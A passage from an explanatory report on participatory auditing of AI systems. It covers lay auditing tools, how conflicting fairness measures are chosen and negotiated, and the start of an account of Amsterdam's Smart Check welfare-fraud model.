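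The prediction may be wrong, so the auditor has to read the comments before reporting a pattern. Even a correct prediction shows only that the system and the auditor disagree. When participants examined a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, some objected to it only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it was never acceptable in their community. A single threshold can't satisfy both groups. Lam told Stanford HAI that developers should see such differences and then decide explicitly whose view to follow.

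*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for auditing AI systems that make pictures from written prompts. It guides users through six activities: exploring, inspecting, reflecting, reporting, discussing and verifying. For example, a user might ask for pictures of a cleaner, notice that nearly all show women with dark skin, reflect on whom this could harm and write a report. Other users can discuss and verify the report, and the developer's staff receive the result. Users can also see worked examples and what other people have tried, which helps those who don't know where to begin.

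On 18 February 2026 the Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) project, led by the University of Glasgow, released a free, open-source workbench intended for auditing any kind of AI system. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026), an audit has four stages. The organisation that starts the audit describes the system in plain language, then invites people who use the system or are subject to its decisions to take part. These participants list good and bad effects, choose how to measure them and decide whether the system passes or fails by their own criteria. Finally, the organisation collects the results and draws up a plan.

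At the retailer, twelve applicants might rate the CV software a pass and three a fail. The workbench records the disagreement, but the retailer decides what to do about it. Although the applicants chose the criteria, they are still only being consulted, on a scale that runs from being informed to holding a veto.

### Comparing lay findings with expert ones

Technical experts had already audited Perspective when Lam and colleagues tested IndieLabel, so the lay findings could be compared with the experts'. The 17 non-technical participants independently found the same sorts of problems as the experts. They also raised problems that, according to Stanford HAI, experts had not flagged. For example, Perspective gave high toxicity scores to comments about sensitive subjects such as race or sexual assault, and to former slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Moderation that relies on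 these scores could silence the people it is supposed to protect.

This is good evidence that lay people can find real problems, because experts had separately reached some of the same conclusions. It is weaker evidence that lay people find problems experts can't, because the experts had chosen their own questions and had not tried to list every fault in Perspective. The experts might have found the other problems if they had looked. The provider has since announced that it will close Perspective (cited in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, 2026), so anyone who wants to repeat the comparison may have to use saved scores.

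A direct comparison would give lay people and experts the same system and the same amount of time. Judges would then decide whether each reported fault was real, without knowing who had reported it. Suppose the experts report 20 faults, of which 18 are real, and the lay people report 40, of which 15 are real, including 6 that the experts missed. The benefit of inviting lay people is those 6 extra faults, and one drawback is the 25 false alarms. None of the evaluations of these tools used this design, so we can't get either figure from them.

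Another way to judge lay findings is to compare them with the measures that specialists normally use. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) did this with search results. In three workshops, 21 people searched a copy of the English Wikipedia for "famous doctor", first with a program that matches keywords and then with a neural model that takes account of meaning. The researchers scored the results on a standard measure of relevance that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant pages near the top. The keyword program scored 0.09 and the neural model scored 1.

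Participants also preferred the neural model, but they noticed that its results were mostly dead European men. Rezk and colleagues argue that conventional audits can leave such problems hidden. Their relevance measures did miss this one, but those measures were never meant to detect a skew by sex or nationality. An expert could have found it by counting the men and women in the top ten results. The Wikipedia copy even came from a research contest on ranking different groups fairly. Participants had just seen a demonstration search for "chemist" that returned few women or people from ethnic minorities, which gave them a strong hint about what to look for.

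Participants' ideas about the cause were more distinctive. The researchers gave them filters and a button that evened out the results across countries and other categories. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". Others asked where the articles came from and wanted a way to report harmful results. An auditor who measured only the ranking would have had less reason to examine the collection of articles or to ask how users could complain.

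The Glasgow project compared lay people's concerns with published lists of the harms AI can cause. Its researchers held workshops with 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents about two systems. One, SPARRA, predicts which patients in Scotland are likely to need hospital treatment in the next year. The other, a prototype called SAM, analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists understand their bonds with their caregivers. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and Johnston (2026) report in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI* that participants suggested effects missing from the lists. Fringi adds in the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026) that the systems' developers did not seem to have thought of some of the participants' points.

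A general list of AI harms is easy to improve on because it was not written with Scottish patients in mind. A nurse or a hospital statistician might have raised the same points as the participants. The participants were also predicting effects, and the workshops did not test whether those effects occur, so their concerns are best treated as questions for an auditor to investigate.

### What lay auditors overlook

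In the last task of the search workshops, Rezk and colleagues tested whether participants would notice a planted fault. They altered the biography of someone unconnected with medicine so that the neural model ranked it among the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants at first accepted the results as genuine. They became suspicious only after the facilitators asked them several times to look more closely, even though they knew they were taking part in an audit and had only five results to check.

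Rezk and colleagues attribute this to trust, because the same model had done well in the earlier tasks. That may be right, but every participant had seen the model do well, and none searched for "Tylenol" with the keyword program, so people might have missed the planted page whatever they thought of the model. No experts attempted the task, so whether they would have done better is unknown. Still, the study shows that a panel finding no fault is poor evidence that a system is sound. An auditor can plant a known fault, as these researchers did, to learn how much a panel misses.

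In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked whether lay people can foresee a system's harms from a description alone. They recruited 110 people online to judge 13 government systems, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing and one that looks for immigration fraud. Each person assessed up to three systems. For each one, they rated how risky a mistake would be, named the groups that the system might harm and chose the group that developers should focus on most.

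The researchers had made their own list of groups at risk from each system. In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group on the list, but on average they named only about half the groups. When race or national origin was on the list, participants named it at least 86% of the time, compared with 50% for gender, 43% for age and 29% for being a parent. The form already included a checklist of groups, so better prompts would have to do more than remind people that these groups exist.

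These percentages measure agreement with the researchers, who had no data on whom the systems had harmed. Participants also named groups that weren't on any of the lists, such as veterans and people of minority sexual orientations. Jackson and colleagues treat these answers as false positives that may reflect a general concern for vulnerable groups. But some of these groups could face harms that the researchers had not thought of, and finding such harms is the main reason to ask lay people. Scoring participants against an expert's list shows which harms they miss, but not whether they have found new ones.

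Participants' risk ratings followed the researchers' own ratings only loosely. On average, participants rated the most dangerous kind of system about half a point higher on a five-point scale than the least dangerous. The system being rated explained 11% of the variation in ratings, and differences between participants explained about another 33%. A small panel's rating could therefore depend more on who is on the panel than on the system. Jackson and colleagues see these stable differences as a sign that people apply consistent values, which is compatible with the figures. Whether or not they are right, an auditor should report the range of the ratings as well as the average.

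Jackson and colleagues also report differences between the groups participants saw as possible victims of bias and the groups they thought developers should prioritise. Participants often named veterans and parents as possible victims but seldom thought developers should focus on them, and they did the reverse with poor people. These differences could easily be chance. The researchers measured how far each count was from what they would expect if both questions had drawn the same pattern of answers. The largest standardised difference they cite is 1.52, and by convention a difference of about 2 is notable. The questions also differed, since participants could name several groups as possible victims but had to choose the most important one for developers. The study gives little reason to think that lay people recognise bias but don't want anyone to fix it.

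### Reports that a developer can use

A developer who receives a complaint needs to know what the person did, what the system produced and why it matters. WeAudit's reporting step prompts users for this kind of detail. Deng and colleagues tested the tool over several weeks with 45 students at an American university, who wrote 164 reports. The researchers and 84 crowd workers then checked the findings, and ten industry practitioners who work on generative AI reviewed the reports. The practitioners thought they could act on the reports and were interested in adding them to their own evaluations.

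In the study, however, the developers only had to imagine using the reports. Developers who approve of a report may still leave the product as it is, as happened at a company in Costanza-Chock and colleagues' interviews, where workshops never led to a change in the model. If many crowd workers see the same stereotype in a set of pictures, the first user probably did not imagine it, but a user they outvote may still be right. Deng and colleagues did not compare the findings with an expert audit or with statistical measures of bias in the same generators.

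Participants in the Glasgow workshops found it easy to name possible problems but daunting to decide how to measure them. An auditor with statistical training can work out how to measure a problem that a patient names. For example, a patient might worry that SPARRA overlooks people who rarely see a doctor. The auditor could take everyone who went into hospital in one year and check whom SPARRA had flagged beforehand. If it had flagged 600 of the 1,000 who often saw a doctor but only 120 of the 400 who rarely did, its true positive rate would be 60% for the first group and 30% for the second.

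The University of Glasgow reports that participants did better with step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures. The workbench includes a stage for creating measures, but the workshops were part of its development, so they don't show how well the finished version works.

Participants also wanted to record benefits, and objected to marking each aspect of a system as a pass or a fail. They suggested a third option for effects that were neither clearly good nor clearly bad. The workbench now covers benefits, but in February the University of Glasgow still described the workbench's result as a pass or fail grade. Such a grade would lose information in a case like SPARRA, where a patient might welcome a prediction that brings an early visit from a nurse but fear the same prediction if an insurer could see it. The developer needs to know about both reactions, and can learn more from a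 written explanation than from a grade.

### AI help for lay auditors

People can send a chatbot an unlimited variety of messages, but an auditor with half an hour can try only a few. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) built AI helpers for people auditing a shopping chatbot. One suggests messages to send. After the conversation, another flags possible failures and a third drafts the report. The human auditor can change or reject anything the helpers produce.

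In February 2026, 71 students on one university course tried the system. Each spent 12 minutes auditing with the helpers and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the helpers first. On average, 14.2% of attempts exposed a failure with the helpers, compared with 4.0% without them. Thirty students did better with the helpers, six did worse, and 35 exposed no failure in either session.

The students decided for themselves what counted as a failure, and nobody checked their decisions independently. The increase could therefore mean that they found more faults, that the helpers persuaded them to call more things faults, or both. Several results suggest that the helpers influenced their judgement:

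- The second helper flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges. In 96% of those 275, the student recorded the same type of failure as the helper, although students counted only 51 of the 310 exchanges as successful attempts.
- Students rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity when they had help, compared with 14% when they worked alone.
- Of 160 reports that the third helper drafted, students submitted 150 without changing a word.

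One student said that with the AI helpers, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it". This lack of thought is a particular problem in a participatory audit, where the report is supposed to convey the participant's view. If the participant submits the helper's draft unread, the developer receives another AI model's opinion under a person's name. In this study, the helpers and the chatbot all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, so they could also have missed the same problems.

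Suggestions at the start of an audit seem less risky. Students tried an average of 3.3 kinds of approach with help and 2.5 without it. Some who had been stuck said the suggestions gave them a way to begin, although a few noticed that they then wrote messages in the same style. An auditor could let people explore on their own first, offer suggestions when they run out of ideas, and leave the judging and reporting to them.

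The study contains little about discrimination in particular. Bias was one of eight types of failure that students could look for, and the average number of types each student covered barely rose, from 2.4 to 2.6, which could be chance. Park and colleagues also interviewed four industry practitioners, who wanted to repeat tests that had found a fault to check whether a repair had worked. They also wanted evidence that the helpers were reliable and up to date, and one asked who had taken part in the audit.

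### Who took part

Researchers mostly recruited people who were easy to reach:

| Study | Who took part | Examples of who was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | 45 students at one American university | People outside universities |
| Di Campli San Vito and colleagues | 17 patient representatives, teachers and parents | The young children whose speech SAM analyses |
| Rezk and colleagues | 21 people recruited on a Glasgow campus, mostly under 35 | People whose pages the search engine ranks |
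| Jackson and colleagues | 110 online participants who had passed a short test on AI bias | People without English or internet access |
| Park and colleagues | 71 students on one course, some of them studying computer science | Sellers whose goods the chatbot recommends |

Only the Glasgow workshops set out to recruit people whom the systems might affect. The others relied on students and online volunteers, who may be better or worse at finding harms than a rejected job applicant would be. Students are used to new software and written exercises, but an applicant knows more about applying for jobs and has more at stake.

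Jackson and colleagues question whether an audit needs a demographically balanced panel. They found no significant relation between participants' risk ratings and their gender, age, income, education or minority status, so they suggest putting more effort into discussion than into representation. The data are weak support for this, because only 14 of the 130 original respondents had a disability and five were immigrants or refugees, too few to reveal any but very large differences. Participants were also rating systems that had never been used to make decisions about them. Two people may agree that a mistake in allocating housing would be serious, while only the one who has lived in a hostel notices that the form requires a permanent address. DeVos and colleagues' finding that people look for bias where they have experienced it themselves is more relevant to that kind of knowledge.

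A small panel can also miss a harm by chance. If one person in 20 would recognise a certain harm, a random panel of 17 people has a 42% chance (0.95 to the power of 17) of including none of them, and a panel of 45 has a 10% chance. It takes 59 people to bring that chance below 5%. But a larger panel drawn from the same places doesn't help if everyone who would recognise the harm belongs to a group that the organisers never contact. If the retailer suspects that its CV software penalises people who took years off to care for a relative, it will learn more about this from five carers than from fifty students.

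## Choosing a fairness measure when the parties disagree

A carer might complain to the retailer that the CV software marks people down for time out of work. To test this complaint, the auditor must decide which outcome to examine, which groups to compare, which fairness measure to use and how large a gap counts as a failure. The measure is the hardest of these to choose, because several reasonable measures conflict with one another.

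### From a complaint to a test

The outcome could be the software's score, a pass to the recruiter, an interview or a job. Scores are easy to test because every applicant has one, but the carer wants an interview.

The choice of groups can hide unfair treatment. If the software penalises every gap in employment, comparing carers with people who took a year off to travel will show no difference. The auditor needs to compare carers with applicants who have no gap.

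The size of the gap depends on how the auditor expresses it. If the software passes 40% of carers and 50% of other applicants, the difference is 10 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.8. For a job where it passes only 4% and 5%, the ratio is the same but the difference is one percentage point.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, count more than 20 popular measures. Algorithm Audit's *Bottom-up algoritmes toetsen* (2023), a presentation by a Dutch non-profit, puts the number at 80. These are some of the common ones:

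| Measure | What should be equal |
|---|---|
| Demographic (or statistical) parity | The share of each group whom the software picks out |
| Conditional statistical parity | That share, among people who are alike in chosen respects, such as job or savings |
| Equal opportunity | The true positive rate |
| Predictive equality | The false positive rate |
| Equalized odds | Both the true and the false positive rate |
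| Predictive parity | Precision |
| Counterfactual fairness | The decision about a person if their sex or age were different |
| Consistency | Decisions about people with similar records |

In *The algorithm audit*, Brown, Davidovic and Hasan suggest a matrix that records how much each feature of a system, such as its accuracy or bias, matters to each stakeholder's interests. The matrix helps an auditor see whom a given measure would protect, but it can't make the measures compatible.

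### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a lender uses software to flag applicants who are likely to default, and refuses everyone flagged. Two groups of 1,000 people apply. In group A 20% would default, and in group B 10% would. In both groups the software flags 60% of the people who would default, and half the people it flags would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 100 |
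| Flagged, would default | 120 | 60 |
| Flagged, would repay | 120 | 60 |
| Would repay | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 120/800 = 15% | 60/900 = 6.7% |

The true positive rate and precision are the same for both groups, yet the lender refuses reliable applicants from group A more than twice as often as those from group B.

Simple algebra shows why. Let p be the base rate, the share of a group's N members who have the trait. Write TPR for the true positive rate, FPR for the false positive rate and PPV for precision (positive predictive value). The software correctly flags N × p × TPR people. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people without the trait gives the false positive rate:

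FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova (2017) published this equation in a slightly different form in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. If precision and the true positive rate are the same in both groups, only the first term differs. It is 0.25 for group A and 0.111 for group B, so group A's false positive rate must be 2.25 times as high as group B's.

The lender can equalise the false positive rates, but then precision or the share of defaulters it catches must differ between the groups. If it sets both rates at 10% and still catches 60% of defaulters in each group, precision becomes 60% in group A and 40% in group B. If it keeps precision at 50% and lowers group A's false positive rate to 6.7% to match group B's, it catches only 27% of group A's defaulters.

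Better prediction makes the conflict less important. With a precision of 90% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 1.7% and 0.7%. Group A's rate would still be 2.25 times the other group's, but far fewer reliable applicants would be refused a loan.

Chouldechova used the equation to explain the dispute over COMPAS, the reoffending score that ProPublica examined. ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants rated high-risk were about equally likely to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. In the Florida county that supplied the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and true positive rates were equal for both groups, this difference in reoffending rates alone would make the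 false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders high-risk.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for software that gives each person a probability instead of a flag. They considered three conditions:

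- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who score 30%, for example, 30% have the trait.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the trait have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people without the trait have the same average score in both groups.

The lender's figures show why these measures conflict. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of defaulters in each group, which is 200 in group A and 100 in group B. Suppose defaulters have an average score of 0.6 in both groups. In group A their scores add up to 120, which leaves 80 for the 800 reliable applicants, an average of 0.10. In group B the defaulters' scores add up to 60, which leaves 40 for the 900 reliable applicants, an average of 0.044, so reliable applicants are scored as riskier in group A than in group B.

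The three conditions can all hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the software predicts perfectly. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that software can come close to meeting all three only when the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result also applies to a loan officer who estimates the risks by hand.

The proofs take the base rates as given, but an auditor should question them. Records of reoffending usually count arrests, so if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded rates differ by more than the true ones. Lenders and employers have no outcome data for the people they turned away.

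### Which measure each party might prefer

The lender has good reason to want equal precision. If a flag were right 60% of the time for one group and 40% for the other, staff would have a reason to treat flagged people differently by group. The vendor may prefer the same measure because its product passes it. The vendor could also cite the impact ratio, which is 0.86 because the lender accepts 76% of group A and 88% of group B.

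A reliable applicant from group A would probably choose the false positive rate, which measures the chance that the lender wrongly refuses someone like her. Her advocates might want equal refusal rates, arguing that group A defaults more often because employers have paid its members less. Equal refusal rates would require the lender to refuse more reliable applicants from group B or lend to more people in group A who then default, which could harm those borrowers too. A regulator may also prefer refusal rates because the lender's records contain them.

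There is some evidence that professions differ in this way. Luo and colleagues cite earlier lending research in which data scientists preferred measures that compare groups, while loan officers cared mainly about how the lender treats individuals.

*FairnessLab*, a free tool, makes such differences explicit. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, designed it around six questions:

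1. What does the decision-maker gain or lose from each outcome?
2. What do the people it judges gain or lose?
3. Which groups should the auditor compare?
4. Which features give people a claim to equal consideration?
5. Is the goal equality, or something else, such as the best result for the worst-off group?
6. How much should the decision-maker give up for fairness?

The tool then scores possible decision rules from each side's point of view and identifies those where any gain for one side would mean a loss for the other. When Hertweck and colleagues applied it to COMPAS, they found decision rules that were fairer and more efficient by their own definitions. The parties may therefore have less to argue about than they think, but someone still has to answer the six questions.

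The parties should agree on a fairness measure before the auditor runs the tests, because anyone who sees the results first can choose the measure that gives the answer they want. The lender's software, for example, passes on precision, the true positive rate and the impact ratio, but fails on the false positive rate.

### Asking people what they consider fair

For *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*, Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) held 90-minute video interviews with four parents and eight social workers or social work students. The interviews were about software like the tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to help staff decide which calls to a child abuse hotline to investigate. Participants explored invented cases modelled on the county's records.

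The researchers asked participants about three approaches: equalized odds, statistical parity and "unawareness", which means leaving a characteristic out of the model. Participants considered each for five characteristics, such as the child's age and the family's race.

| Approach | Favourable answers, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 40 (66.7%) |
| Statistical parity | 26 (43.3%) |
| Unawareness | 25 (41.7%) |

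The lead for equalized odds is less solid than it looks, because the 40 favourable answers came from only eight people, who each favoured it for all five characteristics. Four others rejected it for all five.

The participants' reasons are more useful to an auditor than the totals. Only three of the 12 wanted children of different ages to be rated high-risk at equal rates. Several expected younger children to be at greater risk, and one pointed out that younger children can't yet describe what is happening to them. Many participants wanted accuracy to be high and equal across groups, but most objected to equalising it by making predictions worse for one group. One social worker preferred to know where the software was less accurate, so that staff could find out why. An auditor could report this without choosing a single fairness measure.

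Participants also decided, for each of 14 pairs of cases, which child the software should treat as high-risk. They all agreed on only one pair, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. The study shows that people without technical training can give relevant reasons for preferring a measure. It can't show what parents in general want, particularly parents the agency has investigated, because the researchers recruited through their own social media and parents' groups.

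### Negotiating a choice

Luo and colleagues asked people to reach agreement. They recruited 18 people with no background in AI and showed them software that rated credit as good or bad, using 1,000 records from a well-known German dataset. They used a visual tool to explain eight fairness measures. In a one-hour session alone with a researcher, each person ranked three measures and set the largest gap they would accept. The researchers then put people with different preferences into three teams of six, but one person did not attend the second session.

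No participant ranked demographic parity first, although it is the measure researchers use most. Seven people ranked conditional statistical parity first, six ranked counterfactual fairness first and five ranked consistency first. Two people tied counterfactual fairness and consistency for first place and are counted under both. Most participants wanted to compare people with similar jobs, savings or credit histories.

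On average, they would accept a gap of 9.3 percentage points between groups. Luo and colleagues describe this as stricter than American law, citing the 0.8 ratio, but a gap in points can't be compared directly with a ratio. A gap of 9.3 points gives a ratio of 0.90 if the software approves 90% of the group it favors, but 0.54 if it approves 20%.

The teams negotiated in different ways:

| Team | How it decided | What it chose |
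|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voted to narrow the list, then discussed the two leading measures | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a backup for complaints |
| 2 | Insisted on unanimity, reached a deadlock and then compromised | Conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness and consistency as backups |
| 3 | Debated, with two members leading opposite sides | Counterfactual fairness first, then conditional statistical parity |

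All three teams reached agreement by combining measures, so negotiation can at least produce an answer, but the combinations have weaknesses. Participants tested counterfactual fairness by changing a person's recorded sex, age or foreign-worker status and checking whether the rating changed. Software that never receives a person's sex would pass this test for sex, even if it marked people down for the phrase "women's chess club captain". One participant noticed a similar problem with conditional statistical parity. Credit history and employment depend partly on age, so comparing only people with the same history can hide a disadvantage that comes with age.

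The study also left out the hardest disagreements. All the participants were potential borrowers. No lender, regulator or vendor took part, and nobody stood to lose a loan or a customer because of the choice.

### Letting models vote

A committee can't meet every time an organisation makes a decision, so Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, built a model of each person's views and used it to vote on that person's behalf. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that matches surplus food from shops with organisations that feed people. Staff wanted to spread donations more evenly without making volunteers drive much further.

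Participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and said which should get a donation. Software learned from the answers how much weight each person gave to factors such as travel time and local poverty. Fifteen people also wrote explicit scoring rules, then chose which of their two models, the written or the learned one, represented them better. Ten chose the one learned from their answers.

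For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and third place none, and the option with the most points wins. On average, participants gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

The researchers tested the system on 1,760 past donations. The Gini index, which is 0 when every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 when one receives them all, fell from 68 under the staff's decisions to 42 under the system's. The median journey fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and more food went to poorer areas. These are good results, but the test compared the software only with busy staff. An algorithm designed by experts alone might have done equally well, so the test can't show how much participation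 contributed.

An audit could use the same method to choose among versions of a system. Suppose the lender can have software with equal precision, equal false positive rates or equal refusal rates, and the parties rank them like this:

| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Precision | False positives | Refusals |
| Vendor | Precision | False positives | Refusals |
| Applicants | False positives | Refusals | Precision |
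| Advocates | Refusals | False positives | Precision |

If the four parties have 25 votes each, equal false positive rates win with 125 points, against 100 for precision and 75 for refusals. If the lender has 46 votes, the vendor 24, applicants 19 and advocates 11, precision wins with 140 points, against 119 for equal false positive rates and 41 for refusals. No party changes its opinion between the two cases, so whoever allocates the votes may decide the result.

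A party can also misstate its ranking. If each party has 25 votes and the lender falsely ranks equal false positive rates last, all three options tie on 100 points. *A Participatory Learning Framework for Multi-Stakeholder Decision-Making* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) offers a range of formal rules for reaching a compromise, but it assumes that everyone states their preferences honestly, which is risky when one of the parties is selling the product.

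### Panels that argue a case through

Algorithm Audit brings experts and stakeholders together in independent commissions, each of which considers one case and publishes its advice. The organisation sees this as a supplement to legislation, which leaves many such questions open. It argues that people should settle them in public, with the affected groups involved.

A commission advised against using SIM card type or postcode in software that estimates risk because both can stand in for ethnicity, though SIM card type looks harmless, according to an interview with the European AI & Society Fund, a philanthropic fund. Advice of this kind can help other organisations that face the same question, whereas a private negotiation helps only those who take part. However, deciding which inputs to exclude is easier than deciding which error rate to equalise, since removing a proxy for ethnicity doesn't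 require anyone to accept a higher error rate for their own group.

Discussion may not produce agreement. Webb, Davoust and colleagues, in *A Responsive Engagement Approach to Promote the Development of 'Fairer' Algorithms*, asked 106 people to choose among five ways of allocating university courses. Thirty-four of them took part in focus groups, where long discussion clarified their reasons but brought them no closer to a consensus. Even so, across two scenarios, 77% of choices were for methods that protected the least satisfied student.

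A panel can therefore be useful without being unanimous. If its members all reject one option and split over two others, the auditor can rule out the first and publish the arguments for the other two.

### Explaining the gap

*Explainable Fairness in Regulatory Algorithmic Auditing* (O'Neil, Sargeant and Appel, 2024), a law review article co-written by ORCAA's founder, describes a different approach. The auditor identifies the groups that need protection, chooses an outcome and measures it for each group. If there is a gap, the company must account for it, and the auditor checks whether legitimate differences between the groups explain it.

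ORCAA's *Explainable Fairness* (2022) works through a hypothetical case in car insurance. After finding a gap by race, the auditor adds two legitimate factors, the value of the car and the driver's FICO credit score, to a regression:

outcome = c + β₁ × race + β₂ × value + β₃ × FICO + ε

Here c is a constant and ε is the part the other terms don't explain. The coefficient β₁ is the racial gap that remains among people with similar cars and credit scores. If it is very small or not statistically significant, the analysis stops. Otherwise the insurer has an unexplained disparity.

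The method suits an audit with several parties, because they can argue about a list of factors in ordinary language. That argument can decide the result. At the retailer, the software passed 50% of men and 37.5% of women. Suppose the auditor divides the applicants by whether they have two years of unbroken shop work:

| | Men passed | Women passed |
|---|---|---|
| Two years or more, unbroken | 108 of 180 (60%) | 42 of 70 (60%) |
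| Less | 12 of 60 (20%) | 18 of 90 (20%) |
| All | 120 of 240 (50%) | 60 of 160 (37.5%) |

The gap disappears within each row, and the retailer would say that experience explains it. A carer with ten years in shops and a recent break would reply that her complaint is about counting only "unbroken" experience. The auditor could count total experience instead and see whether the gap returns, but only if someone has raised the objection. Credit scores deserve the same scrutiny, since they may reflect earlier discrimination.

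ORCAA's stopping rule is also too lenient for small companies, whose gaps may not be statistically significant only because the sample is small. An auditor should call such a gap unresolved rather than explained.

### Wording, majorities and the law

Lay preferences may depend on how the auditor asks for them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants understood the same question in three ways. Some thought it was whether equal rates would be enough to make the software fair, others whether fairness required equal rates, and others whether someone should force the software to produce them. Two people with the same view could therefore give opposite answers. At 412 Food Rescue, one staff member emphasised travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, but poverty and income when she wrote rules.

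Auditors can reduce this problem by describing consequences instead of naming measures. For example, they could ask whether the lender should refuse 60 additional reliable applicants from one group to refuse 60 fewer from another. They can also ask the question in two forms and report any difference in the answers. The food charity's employee saw both of her models and chose the one based on comparisons, because travel time mattered most in practice.

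People's views of what is fair can sensibly change with the setting, which is a reason to ask about each use of a system separately. In the study by Webb and colleagues, participants gave more priority to students with high grades when allocating places in medical specialisms than in a minor elective course. Experts' choices of fairness measure aren't neutral, as the COMPAS dispute showed.

Voting can also leave the people most at risk with no influence on the choice. The first team in Luo and colleagues' study agreed to drop the minority's preferences. Lee and colleagues did not include the people who eat the donated food, partly because the charity had no contact details for them. Instead, they relied on staff at the recipient organisations to represent these people. One volunteer worried that the charity's employees, who had the most votes, gave too little weight to poverty.

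Giving the people affected a larger share of the vote would help, but a small group could still be outvoted. The parties could instead agree on limits before they vote, such as a maximum false positive rate for any group, and vote only on options within those limits. The food charity's software also shows how each group of stakeholders ranked a recipient, so the person making the final decision can see who disagreed. An audit report could do the same. Neither remedy helps people who have no part in the vote, and a city choosing a measure for welfare checks, as Amsterdam did, may find it hard to recruit them.

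The most practical objection is that the law may already set the measure, so time spent negotiating over one that the regulator will ignore may look wasted. Chouldechova notes that law or regulation may require equal selection rates in employment, and New York City's audit law prescribes impact ratios for hiring tools. American lenders have run fairness programmes under fair lending law for decades. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) studied how lenders test for discrimination and how the design of the law and its regulations has influenced them.

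But a legal measure is usually a minimum. The retailer can report its impact ratio to the city and also calculate true positive rates for its own audit. The city's law also leaves open whether to study carers, who are not one of the groups it covers.

The law restricts how the parties can correct unfairness more than how they can measure it. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests for different races or sexes, which rules out the simplest way of equalising error rates. The retailer could still lower the pass mark for everyone, or stop the software from counting unbroken employment. The parties should ask a lawyer which corrections are available before they agree on a target, or they may choose one that the retailer can't lawfully meet.

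## When those affected reject the system: Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam consulted a council of welfare recipients and their advocates about Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Parties who negotiate over a fairness measure have usually accepted that the system will be used, but the council never did. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop. The city continued, tried the model on real applicants in 2023 and ended the project that November.

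Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) is an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Lighthouse Reports gives the figures behind it in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Goelzer's *Slimme Check* (2024), titled after the model's Dutch name, presents the city's side and is on the city's research site, Openresearch.amsterdam.

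### What the city wanted to replace

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. Payments may be late during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city who used to investigate fraud.

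Dutch authorities had used algorithms for such work before, with terrible results. The national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, most of them migrants or children of migrants, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had also used a scorecard, since discontinued, that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

The city began designing Smart Check in 2019. It wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it did investigate, and treat groups more equally than caseworkers did. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Because people have to pay back any excess benefits they receive, it also expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as preventing such debts rather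 than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

### The model and its training data

Smart Check scored each application on 15 characteristics, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates the score largely by adding a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see which ones raised the score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

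*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Algorithm Register of government algorithms, lists three human steps after the model flagged an application. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, another investigated, and someone in a different department made the decision. The model could not refuse anyone benefits, but its flag could lead to an investigation.

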